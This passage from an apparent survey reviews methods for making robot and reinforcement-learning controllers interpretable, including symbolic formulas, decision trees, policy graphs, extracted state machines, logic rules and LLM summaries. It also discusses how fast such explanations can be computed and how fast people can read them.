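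Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, used symbolic regression on two much easier problems, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole attached to a cart. The formulas used only addition, multiplication and division. Regression alone gave formulas that performed worse than the network, so they added a second stage that adjusted the constants to raise the return. This brought the average return to a level comparable to the network's. But the second stage did not try to match the network's actions, so the final formulas explain the network less directly.

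Despite their good averages, the formulas failed seriously from some starting positions, keeping the system in a low-reward motion for a long time and in some cases for ever. Cyranka and colleagues proved that these motions exist by calculating with ranges of numbers that are certain to contain the true values, which rules out rounding errors as the cause. In these two problems, the formulas were simpler but less robust, with significantly more such failures than either the original networks or small networks distilled from them.

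This complicates the argument that a short formula is safer because an engineer can read it. A robot's behaviour depends on both the formula and the physics, so an engineer can understand every term and still not notice that the robot gets stuck. But a system this simple makes it possible to prove that the fault exists, which is much harder with a large network.

### Learning the readable policy directly

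Researchers can avoid distillation if they find a way around the missing gradients that make formulas and ordinary trees hard to train.

*Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021) describes one solution for formulas. A neural network generates candidate formulas one symbol at a time. Each candidate controls the system in simulation, and its return is its score. The training algorithm adjusts the network to generate more formulas like the highest-scoring ones. Because the score measures closed-loop performance from the beginning, a formula that imitates the original controller well but lets the robot fall gets no credit for the imitation.

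Robots with several joints need several formulas at once, which makes the search much larger. For these robots, the researchers used a procedure called anchoring, which starts from a trained neural network and replaces its outputs with formulas one at a time. Anchoring is therefore partly a form of distillation. Across eight benchmark tasks, the formulas had a better average rank and average reward than seven standard deep-learning algorithms.

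Marton and colleagues found a way to train ordinary decision trees directly, with a method called SYMPOL. Each node of the tree tests whether an input $s_i$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. SYMPOL writes the test as

$$\text{round}\big(\sigma(s_i - \tau)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and rounding its output gives a yes or no. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the program ignores it when calculating how to adjust $\tau$. It handles the choice of which input each node tests in a similar way. This makes the gradient approximate, but the policy that acts is a true decision tree throughout training. A neural network estimates future rewards during training and can be discarded afterwards.

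Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with trees distilled from a neural network by a form of DAgger. Higher returns are better, and the last row gives the average size of the trees:

| Task | SYMPOL tree | Distilled tree, depth 5 | Distilled tree, depth 8 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |
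| MountainCar | 94 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |
| Average number of nodes | 50.5 | 60.3 | 291.6 | – |

SYMPOL's advantage is largest on Pendulum, where a small distilled tree loses most of what the network learned. On LunarLander, all the trees perform far worse than the network. LunarLander's observation has only eight numbers, compared with HalfCheetah's 17, and none of the tasks involves a walking robot. Marton and colleagues suggest that the method may not be ideal for modelling physical relationships, because each node can test only one input against one threshold. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats this view that trees work best with categorical inputs.

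The clearest benefit of a readable policy in their study came from a small grid world, where an agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal. The agent always succeeded in training, but its tree showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, which was enough because the goal was always in the same corner. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They retrained it with random positions, and the new tree included tests for where the goal was. Neural networks made the same mistake, but someone would have had to think of the right test to find it in them.

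Training a tree or formula directly is better when an engineer can replace the network and the tree or formula can do the task. It does not explain a network already in use, because a SYMPOL tree trained on the same task is a different policy and may have learned a different way of moving.

### Readable outputs on a physical robot

The researchers tested all of these distilled and directly learned policies in simulation or video games. On a real robot, a distilled copy would also have to handle sensor noise, delays and ground contact that differ from the simulator's, and it might amplify deviations that it corrects in simulation.

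*A Trainable CPG Framework for Quadruped Locomotion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a physical robot's controller more readable in a different way. Eight artificial neurons form a *central pattern generator*, a small circuit that produces a repeating rhythm, like those that drive walking in animals. This circuit sets the timing of the four legs. A learned policy adjusts six physically meaningful quantities that describe the path of the feet. A separate network, trained in advance and shared by all four legs, converts the rhythm and these quantities into joint angles.

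In simulation, the controller switched successfully between walk, trot, pace, bound and pronk (a gait in which all four feet leave the ground together) in 99.39% of trials. The trials covered every pair of gaits, at speeds from 0.5 to 2 metres per second. Liu and colleagues then demonstrated all five gaits and the transitions between them on a Unitree Go2 quadruped.

An engineer watching this robot can see which gait it is attempting and how the policy is adjusting it, without fitting a surrogate. But the design does not show why the policy makes a particular adjustment. A tree or EBM could still help explain that, and might be easier to fit and read than Acero and Li's copies because it would predict six meaningful quantities instead of twelve joint targets.

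## Summarising behaviour as abstract states, rules and logic

A summary only has to help a person understand what the controller does, so it doesn't need to supply every joint target at every control step, as a surrogate that takes over from the network would. It can replace most of the numbers with *predicates*, which are statements such as "foot in contact" or "object grasped" that are either true or false at each moment.

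Most summary methods follow the same steps. Someone chooses the predicates, and a program works out which are true at each moment of a recording. The program then groups similar moments into abstract states and counts how often each state follows another. The result is a graph, a set of rules or a few sentences. Some methods change the order. The phase graphs of HalfCheetah, for instance, came from clustering first and looking at images afterwards.

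### From a log to a graph and a rule

Here is an invented example. A robot arm moves blocks from a table to a bin, and a program logs its observation twice a second. An engineer defines two predicates. "Holding" is true when the fingers measure at least 1 newton of force, and "over bin" is true when the hand is within 8 centimetres of the bin's centre, measured horizontally. These give three abstract states:

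- *empty hand*: not holding, wherever the hand is
- *carrying*: holding, but not over the bin
- *over the bin*: holding, and over the bin

Suppose the log contains these transitions, with each count also given as a share of its row:

| Current state | Next: empty hand | Next: carrying | Next: over the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty hand | 48 (80%) | 12 (20%) | 0 |
| Carrying | 2 (4%) | 36 (75%) | 10 (21%) |
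| Over the bin | 10 (50%) | 0 | 10 (50%) |

The graph has three nodes, with an arrow for every entry above zero. Its main loop runs from empty hand to carrying to over the bin and back. The arrow from carrying straight back to empty hand represents dropped blocks. Its 4% label makes drops look rare, but the arm dropped two of the 12 blocks it picked up, or 17%. As with Walker2D's phase scores, the label depends on how often the program logs. At 50 Hz, the same carries would fill about 1,200 steps and the label would be 0.17%. Counting only changes of state avoids this problem.

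A rule for the gripper could be "open if holding and over bin". If the controller opened the gripper at ten steps, all while holding a block over the bin, the rule covers every opening. But it also applies at the other ten steps over the bin, when the arm was still lowering the block. A third predicate for the hand's height might exclude those steps.

### Putting labels on groups of states

In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) built a system that lets a robot describe its own policy and answer questions from the people working with it. The system can describe controllers made of hand-written conditions and ones trained by reinforcement learning, with or without a neural network. One of its purposes was to help non-experts find faults.

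*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) reports that Hayes and Shah's method labels a group of states using only predicates that are true in every state of the group. If exceptions are independent, a predicate that is true 99% of the time has a 37% chance of being true throughout a group of 100 states, and less than a 1% chance in a group of 500. When McCalmon and colleagues applied the method to CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, it produced no label for one of the groups.

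CAPS uses a looser test, in which a predicate has to be true in more than a chosen share of the group's states. The user also specifies which predicates exclude each other, such as "moving left" and "moving right", and CAPS joins these with "or". It joins other pairs with "and" if they tend to be true together, and otherwise with "or". Every group gets a label, but some labels give very little information. For the group that Hayes and Shah's method could not label, CAPS described the cart as moving either left or right and being either on the left or in the middle.

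### Deciding which states belong together

Grouping states by predicates alone, as in the pick-and-place example, ignores what the policy does in them. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, start from the policy instead. Their program first separates the recorded states by the action the policy takes. It then looks for a yes-or-no feature that makes a large difference to the expected return within a group, and splits the group on that feature. The importance of a feature $f$ is

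$$I_f = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average expected returns of the states in which the feature is false and true, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of such states. The splitting stops when every importance, ignoring its sign, is below a threshold. The groups become the nodes of an *abstract policy graph*, and the program estimates the transitions by counting.

Topin and Veloso tested the method on an invented manufacturing task, in which an agent has to make some items before it can make others. With 15 items there are 32,768 possible states. The program correctly identified whether a feature mattered in a given state more than 93% of the time when given only a tenth of the non-terminal states. The graphs also stayed small. Each added item doubled the number of states, up to about a billion, but the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items.

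The task has a short list of actions and true-or-false features. A walking robot has neither, so an engineer would have to divide both its observations and its joint commands into categories before applying the method.

CAPS handles continuous observations by clustering them. It takes at most 500 steps of the policy's behaviour and scatters artificial points evenly among the recorded ones. It then trains a decision tree to tell the two kinds apart. The tree's boundaries surround the dense regions of real data, which become the clusters. Cutting the tree at a different height gives a larger or smaller graph, and the program picks the height that minimises

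$$\text{value error} + \text{average action entropy} + \alpha \times \text{number of clusters}$$

The first term is high when the graph's transitions predict the wrong expected return, and the second is high when the policy takes many different actions within a cluster. The constant $\alpha$ sets the penalty for size. The predicates are only labels added afterwards, so choosing them poorly makes the graph harder to read but does not change its structure.

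McCalmon and colleagues tested whether people understood the graphs by showing 120 online workers Mountain Car, in which a car has to climb a hill that is too steep for its engine. The trained policy rocks the car back and forth to gain speed and stops accelerating once the car is high on the opposite slope. The workers were given a picture of the car and a graph, and had to find the matching node and then predict the next action. Both answers were right in 70% of responses with CAPS graphs, 16% with graphs made using Zahavy and colleagues' method, and 3% with graphs made using Topin and Veloso's. The paper's abstract reports a wider gap, 80% against 10%, but only for the 20 responses per method that took the longest.

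The rival graphs had no written labels, so the study mainly shows the value of labels. A worker who sees a car on the left slope can easily find a node whose label mentions the left slope. Adding the same kind of labels to Topin and Veloso's graph would have tested whether CAPS also groups states better. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) later extended CAPS with counterfactual descriptions of what would have happened in other circumstances.

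### Adding risk to the graph

A CAPS graph shows what the agent tends to do, but not whether it is in danger. *xSRL* (2025), by Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, adds to each node an estimate of future reward and an estimate of the future cost of breaking safety constraints, such as by hitting a wall. Two networks learn these estimates from the policy's behaviour, without access to its weights, and the program averages them over the states in each node. If the agent has a separate safety policy that can override the main one, the arrows also show which policy usually chose the action.

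Shefin and colleagues tested xSRL on two simulated tasks with continuous movements, in which an agent has to reach a goal without colliding with anything. In the task they report in most detail, the graph predicted the agent's action correctly at 63% of steps. This fell to 43% when an attacker replaced some of the agent's actions with harmful ones, and to between 32% and 34% for agents with added safety measures. The introduction gives the error in the risk estimates as below 33.5%, but in the results table only one of the five agents is below that level, and the other four range from 43% to 63%.

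In the user study, 270 people answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. Each person saw only the two estimates at selected moments, a CAPS graph, or an xSRL graph:

| Explanation | Correct answers, attacked agents without protection | Correct answers, attacked agents with protection |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
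| CAPS | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| xSRL | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Both kinds of graph clearly helped with the unprotected agents, but adding risk estimates made no difference there. The size of xSRL's advantage on protected agents is uncertain because the published figures conflict. The paper's separate CAPS results for the three protected agents (80%, 40.2% and 73.3%) average 64.5%, not the reported 73.7%. When participants had to pick the safer of two agents, xSRL did worse than CAPS for one safety method (70% against 83%), the same for another, and slightly better for the third.

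The risk estimates may be more useful to developers. Shefin and colleagues used the graph to find high-risk states and forced the agent to take harmful actions there. Attacking half of the time reduced the agent's safety score by about 72%. They then added a shield that switches to the safety policy whenever the estimated risk passes a threshold. A comparison with attacks on randomly chosen states would show how much the graph helped find the weak points.

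### Extracting a state machine from a network's memory

Policies with memory offer another source of abstract states. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turned the memory of such networks into a finite-state machine, a list of states with an action for each and a table of which state comes next. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the trained network and record its memory values and its processed observations.
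2. Train one autoencoder on the memory values and another on the observations. Each has to compress its input into a code whose entries can only be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert both autoencoders into the network, so that everything it remembers or observes passes through these codes. If performance drops, retrain the network to match its original actions.
4. Run the modified network and list every code that occurs and every transition between codes.
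5. Merge states wherever this leaves the machine's actions unchanged.

For the Atari game Pong, step 4 gave 373 memory states, and step 5 reduced them to three without lowering the score. The next state depended only on the current observation, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy didn't need its memory. In Bowling, the machine followed a fixed sequence of actions regardless of the image.

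The method did worse on Breakout, where the original network scored 773 and the best machine 423. After clearing the first wall of bricks, the player has to press a button to continue. This happens so rarely that the autoencoders reproduced it poorly, and the machine waited until time ran out.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found a problem with step 5 too. Merging preserves the actions but puts unrelated situations into the same state, so nobody could work out what the states meant. They kept the full machine and simplified only the drawing, for example by showing a long unbranched sequence as a single arrow. One machine for Bowling had 630 states, but the next state depended on the observation in only five of them.

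They then tested whether these decision points mattered by removing one branch at a time and running the machine again. In all seven Atari games, they could remove every decision point with no loss of score, leaving policies that don't use the screen input. One Pong machine had a single decision point, which distinguished odd from even rounds by a tiny difference in the ball's position, and it still played perfectly without it.

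This is almost the opposite of the earlier conclusion that the Pong policy relies on observations and ignores memory. Both can be true because the game was fully deterministic, so an observation and a count of elapsed steps carry the same information, much like the A1's overlapping inputs.

The results on control tasks are more relevant to robots. For CartPole, the pruned machine had two decision points, one for pushing left and one for pushing right. It switched from left to right when the pole's velocity passed a threshold. For Lunar Lander, which requires landing a spacecraft with three thrusters, pruning still left 184 decision points in one machine and 230 in another. Danesh and colleagues also report that adding randomness to the Atari games produced machines with many states, which hardly overlapped from one run to the next. Sensor noise and uneven ground may well have the same effect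 on a physical robot.

### Temporal logic

A rule such as "open if holding and over bin" refers to a single moment. *Temporal logic* adds operators for time, such as **G** ("at every moment from now on") and **U** ("until"). For the invented pick-and-place arm, an engineer could write

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{holding} \rightarrow (\text{holding}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{over bin})\big)$$

which means that whenever the hand holds a block, it keeps holding it until it is over the bin. A program can check the formula against the log and find the two carries that break it.

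To check everything a controller could do, rather than only what a log shows it did, a program needs a finite description of the controller. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) uses Koul and colleagues' autoencoder to convert a network's memory into a small set of states, then builds a table of which state follows each combination of state, action and new observation. The observations in these problems already come from a finite list, so only the memory needs converting.

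A proof about the extracted controller applies to the robot only if the robot runs that controller. If the robot still runs the original network, the proof does not cover any behaviour lost in the extraction, such as the button press in Breakout.

Temporal logic can also be used to answer users' questions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 system by An and colleagues for a transport service. Users ask why the planner chose an action or what would have happened otherwise. The system turns the question into a formula, checks it against the possible futures that the planner explored, and answers by filling in a prepared sentence. A trained policy explores no futures when it acts, so a similar system for a walking robot would need a simulator or some other model to generate them.

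### Learning rules from examples

Veronese and colleagues generate the rules automatically with *inductive logic programming*. The user defines the predicates, and the program records which were true each time the agent acted. It then searches for the shortest set of rules that gives the action the agent took and excludes those it did not take. One of their tasks is a simulated warehouse in which two robots fetch shelves. A learned rule reads

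`forward :- V1 <= 1; ego(n); good_shelf(north, V1).`

In words, the robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf that needs delivering is at most one cell to the north.

The main contribution is a set of four metrics for such rules. The *activation rate* of an action $a$ is

$$\alpha(a) = \frac{\text{steps at which the agent took } a \text{ and the rules implied } a}{\text{steps at which the agent took } a}$$

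In the pick-and-place example, the gripper rule has an activation rate of 100% because it covered all ten openings. The formula does not count the ten steps at which the rule applied but the gripper stayed closed, so a rule to open the gripper at every step would also get 100%. The search for rules discourages such rules by penalising those that imply actions the agent did not take, but the activation rate does not show whether any remain. Identifying them would also require the share of each rule's predictions that are correct.

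*Feature coverage* is the share of the conditions in the rules that mention a given predicate. It counts a rule that applied once as heavily as one that applied a thousand times. Veronese and colleagues also tested predicates more directly by scrambling the values inside one predicate and recalculating the activation rate. In the warehouse, scrambling what the robot was carrying or where the shelves were lowered the rate most, while scrambling the other robot's position had little effect.

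The last two metrics compare two sets of rules. *Syntactic distance* measures how many rules they have in common, and *semantic distance* measures how often they imply the same actions. For the actions $A_1$ and $A_2$ that two sets imply in the same situation, the semantic distance is

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{|A_1 \cap A_2|}{|A_1 \cup A_2|}$$

If one set implies "slower" and the other implies both "slower" and "idle", they share one action out of two, so the distance is 0.5. Semantic distance is usually the better guide, because the syntactic measure treats a rule as entirely different when "distance at least 3" changes to "distance at least 4". During training, the two warehouse robots' rules grew more alike in what they implied for most actions, even though the rules themselves stayed different. The distances kept changing after the return had levelled off, so an engineer could use them to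 detect policy changes that the return doesn't show.

The rules described the warehouse robots poorly. The overall activation rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The paper defines this rate as a sum over actions, in which case the average for the four actions would be even lower. Rules for picking up and putting down shelves were the most reliable and held up best in larger warehouses.

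Veronese and colleagues treat the activation rate partly as a sign of how settled the agent's behaviour is, but a low rate can also mean that the predicates are inadequate. In a driving task, the rate was lowest for keeping a constant speed, which the agent did in many different situations. None of the listed predicates describes the car's own speed, so the rules could not distinguish cruising from creeping forward.

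### Summaries written by language models

*From Actions to Words* (2025) uses a language model to summarise an agent's strategy. A program called a captioner first turns each observation and action into a sentence, for instance by listing where the objects are on a grid map. The system collects these sentences while the agent runs and sends them to the language model.

The captioner replaces the list of predicates, but someone still has to decide what its captions mention. If the captions for the pick-and-place arm leave out the block's weight, the language model has no evidence that weight matters. The number of captions is another obstacle for fast controllers, since one minute at 50 Hz produces 3,000.

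A fluent summary can still be wrong. When Ahmed and colleagues had a language model diagnose failures from the named features of a robot-arm policy, it identified the right type of failure in fewer than a third of cases. One way to check a summary is to turn each sentence into a rule and test it on a part of the log that the language model that wrote the summary did not receive. For "the arm releases blocks only over the bin", one can count the releases elsewhere. A sentence about motives, such as "the arm hurries to save time", can't be turned into a rule this way and should be removed.

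### Where the predicates come from

All of these methods need a person to decide what to name, except state-machine extraction, which needs one afterwards to work out what the codes mean. Topin and Veloso note that Hayes and Shah's system relied on an operator to mark the important variables and functions. The physical robot must also be able to measure the predicates with its noisy sensors, which is known as the *grounding* problem.

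Small error rates matter because the robot acts many times a second. Suppose a contact detector is right at 98% of time steps. At 50 Hz it is wrong about once a second, and each isolated error adds two false transitions to the graph, one out of the correct state and one back. A foot that steps twice a second makes four real transitions in that time, so about a third of the recorded transitions would be false.

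Thresholds cause similar trouble even with perfect sensors. If the force on a foot hovers around the threshold, the predicate flickers between true and false even though the movement is smooth. Engineers can set a higher threshold for entering a state than for leaving it, or ignore changes that last only a time step or two. But a slipping foot may lose contact for only that long, so ignoring brief changes could hide the slip an investigator is looking for.

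Learning the predicates from data avoids some arbitrary choices. Koul and colleagues' codes need no human labels, and Danesh and colleagues worked out what the codes meant in CartPole by calculating which inputs affected them most. In Lunar Lander they could explain individual decision points but not briefly describe the whole machine. The names for features of robot-arm policies still came from a list of concepts that people had written.

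### What a coarse graph hides

Every graph here treats the states in a node as interchangeable. Suppose three of the twelve blocks in the pick-and-place log were heavy, and the arm dropped two of those and none of the light ones. The "carrying" node combines them and gives a drop rate of 17%, which is too low for heavy blocks and too high for light ones. The problem gets worse when a graph predicts several steps ahead. When Topin and Veloso added randomness to their manufacturing task, their graphs predicted actions less accurately at longer horizons, probably because the transitions are averages over each node.

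The obvious remedy is to split the node into "carrying a heavy block" and "carrying a light block", which gives estimated drop rates of two in three and zero in nine. With so few carries, though, standard 95% confidence intervals run from about 9% to 99% for heavy blocks and from 0% to 34% for light ones. Further splits would widen the intervals. A graph that prints only "67%" and "0%" hides this uncertainty, so it should also give the counts or the intervals. The intervals also assume that the carries are independent. Successive control steps are not independent, so treating them as separate evidence would make the intervals far too narrow.

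Automatic splitting can miss a rare condition even when it is important. In Topin and Veloso's formula, a feature that changes the expected return by 6 has an importance of 3 if it is true in half of the states. If it is true in only 1% of them, the importance is

$$6 \times \sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 0.6$$

which is below the threshold of 1 that they used, so the program would leave the dangerous states mixed in with the safe ones. The average risk in an xSRL node has the same weakness. If 99 states have a risk of 0.01 and one has a risk of 0.9, the node shows about 0.02. Showing the highest risk in each node as well as the average would reveal the exception.

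Grouping states cannot recover an event that is missing from the recording. CAPS uses 500 time steps, which last only ten seconds on a robot with a 50 Hz controller. If the robot stumbles on average once in 1,000 time steps, and the stumbles are independent, there is a 61% chance that the recording contains none. Recording for longer helps, as does pushing the robot or starting it in awkward postures. Transition frequencies from the pushes and awkward starts do not describe ordinary operation, so an engineer would need to keep them in a separate graph.

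## Explaining a controller at the speed it runs

Researchers usually compute explanations from recordings, after the robot has stopped. Explaining a controller while the robot is moving is harder because the computer has to finish each explanation in time and a person needs time to use it. A controller that runs at 50 Hz starts a new control step every 20 milliseconds, which is demanding for some programs and far too fast for anyone to read an explanation of each step.

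### The time left in a control step

A small policy uses very little of a 20-millisecond control step. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) describes a drone whose own microcontroller runs a network with 15 inputs, two hidden layers and four motor commands as outputs. Evaluating the network once takes 93.4 microseconds, and the whole control loop takes 137.6. At 50 Hz, the processor would have time to evaluate the network about 210 more times in every step.

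Evaluating a small policy many times per control step can also use little energy. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026), the most demanding policy ran 100 times a second on a 128 MHz microcontroller and used about 0.01% of a very small quadrotor's power budget. Ten thousand evaluations a second, or 200 per 20-millisecond step, would use about 1% of that budget, if the processor could compute them fast enough.

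Larger policies leave less time to compute an explanation. *Decentralized Real-Time Planning for Multi-UAV Cooperative Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025) reports a drone policy that took 97 milliseconds to run on a Raspberry Pi 5, out of the 100 milliseconds available per control step at 10 Hz. The researchers eventually ran their networks on a laptop and sent the results to the drones over Wi-Fi.

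In *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), a manipulation policy on a desktop graphics card took 28 milliseconds to make a prediction in a task with 33-millisecond steps, and 38 milliseconds in a task with 50-millisecond steps. But each prediction covers 16 or 24 steps, so the computer doesn't have to make a new one at every step. Sixteen steps at 30 Hz last about half a second, which leaves plenty of time to explain the whole movement.

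An explanation can also finish after the step it explains. Running it on a second processor is safer because it then never delays the motor commands. But if each explanation takes longer than the 20-millisecond step, that processor falls further behind with every step. At 10 seconds per explanation, explaining every step would take 500 processors, and each explanation would still be 10 seconds late.

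### Methods that run the policy many times

Some of the best-known methods explain an action by changing the inputs and running the policy again. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, are the main example. Let $v(C)$ be the average output when the program knows only the inputs in the set $C$. The contribution of input $i$, out of a full set $F$ of $n$ inputs, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

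The Shapley value of input $i$ is the average change from adding that input, over every possible order of adding the inputs. Suppose a torque averages 0 when neither height nor speed is known, 0.3 with height alone, 0.1 with speed alone, and 0.6 with both. Height adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.4. Speed has the remaining 0.2.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) points out that the number of sets doubles with every extra input. The drone's 15 inputs form 32,768 sets. Evaluating each set once, at 93.4 microseconds per evaluation, takes 3.1 seconds, or about 150 control steps at 50 Hz. But each $v(C)$ is an average over the possible values of the unknown inputs, and estimating it with 100 evaluations per set would take about five minutes for a single explanation.

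Practical programs use approximate methods such as SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, and LIME, which randomly changes the inputs and fits a simple linear model to the results. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, warned that such methods can still require too much computation for robots to use in real time.

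*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) timed seven methods for rating how much each input influenced an action. The tests ran on a desktop computer with a 16-core processor and used policies that played games, so the results are only a rough guide to robots. In Lunar Lander, which has 8 inputs, every method took less than 0.15 seconds per explanation. A controller running at 50 Hz takes seven and a half steps in 0.15 seconds. In a basketball game with 520 inputs, GradientSHAP and TabularLIME averaged about 10 seconds per explanation, or 500 steps.

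The paper's own method, TabularSHAP, took only 0.003 seconds on the basketball game. It fits a collection of decision trees to recorded states and actions, then calculates Shapley values with a fast algorithm designed for trees. These values explain the trees, which may rely on different inputs than the network does.

*SIA* (2026) reports a similar gap for a controller that manages a communications network. Its method translates the inputs into symbols, updates a graph and scores each input's influence in 0.65 milliseconds, compared with 141 milliseconds for SHAP and 159 for LIME on the same task. SHAP and LIME would still be fast enough for that controller, which acts once a second, but on a 50 Hz robot each explanation would take seven or eight control steps.

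Beechey and Şimşek move most of the computation into training. One extra network learns to predict the policy's output when some inputs are missing, and a second learns to predict the Shapley values. At run time, a single pass through the second network gives the contributions of all the inputs, and a small correction makes them add up to the right total. Their method explains the probability of choosing an action from a list, so joint torques would need a different formulation. The predicted values can also be wrong, so someone would have to check a sample of them against the slow calculation.

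### Work before the run and work at every step

Slow preparation is usually harmless. A search for a formula may take hours, but the robot can evaluate the finished formula almost instantly. Most of the methods in the two main families divide the work this way:

| Method | Before the run | At each step |
|---|---|---|
| PCA map | Find the two directions | 34 multiplications for HalfCheetah |
| UMAP map | Arrange the recorded points | Find the nearest recorded points and adjust the new point's position |
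| Sparse autoencoder | Learn the features | One pass through the encoder |
| Decision tree | Collect data and fit the tree | About a dozen threshold tests |
| EBM | Fit the curves | 102 look-ups for HalfCheetah, or 918 with all pairs of inputs |
| Formula | Search for it | Fewer than 90 operations per joint at Acero and Li's complexity limit |
| Graph or rules | Group states or learn rules | Test the predicates and find the current node or rule |
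| Sampled Shapley values or LIME | Little or nothing | Often hundreds or thousands of policy evaluations |
| Learned Shapley values | Train the extra networks | A few network evaluations |

To place a new HalfCheetah observation on an existing UMAP map of 5,000 recorded ones, a simple program compares all 17 numbers with each recorded point. That takes 85,000 multiplications, not much more than one pass through the policy's 72,000 weights. Adjusting the new point's position takes more computation, but the program doesn't have to rebuild the map. Standard t-SNE is less suitable because it has no built-in rule for placing new points.

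A phase label can also be late because it depends on data from the next step. In their follow-up, Yasui and colleagues described each moment partly by the next observation and the next action, so a live version would have to wait one control step to identify the current phase. On HalfCheetah a phase lasts about one step, so the label would arrive as the phase ended.

Not every surrogate is quick to use. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, answer questions such as "What would have made the controller act differently?" They first fit a *linear model tree*, a decision tree with a linear formula in each leaf instead of a fixed value. For each question, the program then does the following:

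1. Find the leaf for the robot's current state and list the other leaves from nearest to furthest.
2. Within a leaf, search for a state that differs little from the current one, and in few inputs, but leads to a very different action.
3. Put that state into the original network to get the action it would really have taken.

Step 3 ensures that the answer is true of the network and not just of the tree. On a laptop processor, the search took an average of 0.21 seconds for a pendulum and 0.036 seconds for a simulated vessel docking in a harbour. The researchers call this real time because people take longer to understand the answer. However, a controller running at 50 Hz would complete about ten control steps during the pendulum search and two during the vessel search.

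Some of the answers for the pendulum were also physically impossible because they moved the tip off its circular path. Describing the pendulum by its angle solved this. The researchers expect a similar change of inputs to be much harder for the vessel. Adding physical constraints can make the search harder.

The measurements from *SIA* and *XRL-Bench* suggest that readable models need not be slow, and a dozen threshold tests take much less computation than a pass through most policy networks. Kohler and colleagues use short computing time as an indirect measure of readability. Oh (2025), in *Towards Cognitive Collaborative Robots*, writes that trees and symbolic graphs take too long for tasks such as fast industrial handovers, but gives no timings. This concern is more plausible where the symbols come from camera images, since recognising "cup" or "hand" may take far longer than looking up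 a node.

Long preparation does become a problem if the policy keeps learning. In *Beyond Action Residuals*, one training update took 3 milliseconds in the faster task. At that speed, a policy could go through about 39,000 updates in the 118 seconds it took to build a 50-leaf linear model tree for the docking vessel. The finished tree would describe an outdated policy. Beechey and Şimşek address this by continuing to train the explanation networks as the policy changes.

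### How much time a person needs

Even if explanations took no time to compute, a person couldn't follow one for every step. In Yasui and colleagues' transition table for HalfCheetah, only 244 of 4,995 transitions stay in the same phase, so a phase lasts 1.05 control steps on average, or about 53 milliseconds. At an ordinary reading speed of four words a second, a ten-word sentence takes 2.5 seconds to read. In that time, the cheetah would go through nearly 50 more phases and run about 25 metres.

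Phases on Ant and Walker2D last several steps, but that still leaves little time to read an explanation. Ten of Ant's steps take half a second, enough to read two words.

Understanding an explanation takes longer than reading it. In a user study in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), participants who received explanations took an average of 3.55 minutes per scenario, and those who did not took 3.68 minutes, a difference that was not statistically significant. These times include watching a video, choosing answers and writing a short justification, with no deadline. The explanations didn't measurably slow people down, but the study can't show how well people would use them in a few seconds.

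Explanations written by language models also add a delay. *Trust Through Transparency* (2025) describes a mobile robot that uses a Raspberry Pi 4 and explains its navigation in words. Over 88 measurements, the delay ranged from 6 to 51 seconds and averaged about 20 seconds. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) informally estimates a delay of 10 to 20 seconds for its own system. The researchers consider this acceptable after the event but a problem in live conversation, and they expect smaller models to be faster.

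Faster hardware would shorten these delays but not the time a person needs to read an explanation. For live use, designers therefore have to show less information or show it less often.

### Running a surrogate beside the expert

One approach is to let the network control the robot while a surrogate explains each action. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, designed this for the simulated docking vessel. Both models receive the vessel's position, speed and distance from obstacles. The network sets the thrusters. The tree finds the matching leaf, and the program reads each input's contribution from the leaf's linear formula:

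$$I_i = \frac{w_i x_i}{\sum_j |w_j x_j|}$$

Here $x_i$ is the input's value and $w_i$ is its coefficient in the leaf. If one input contributes 3 and another −1, their shares are 0.75 and −0.25. The calculation is small, with at most 12 threshold tests and five short formulas.

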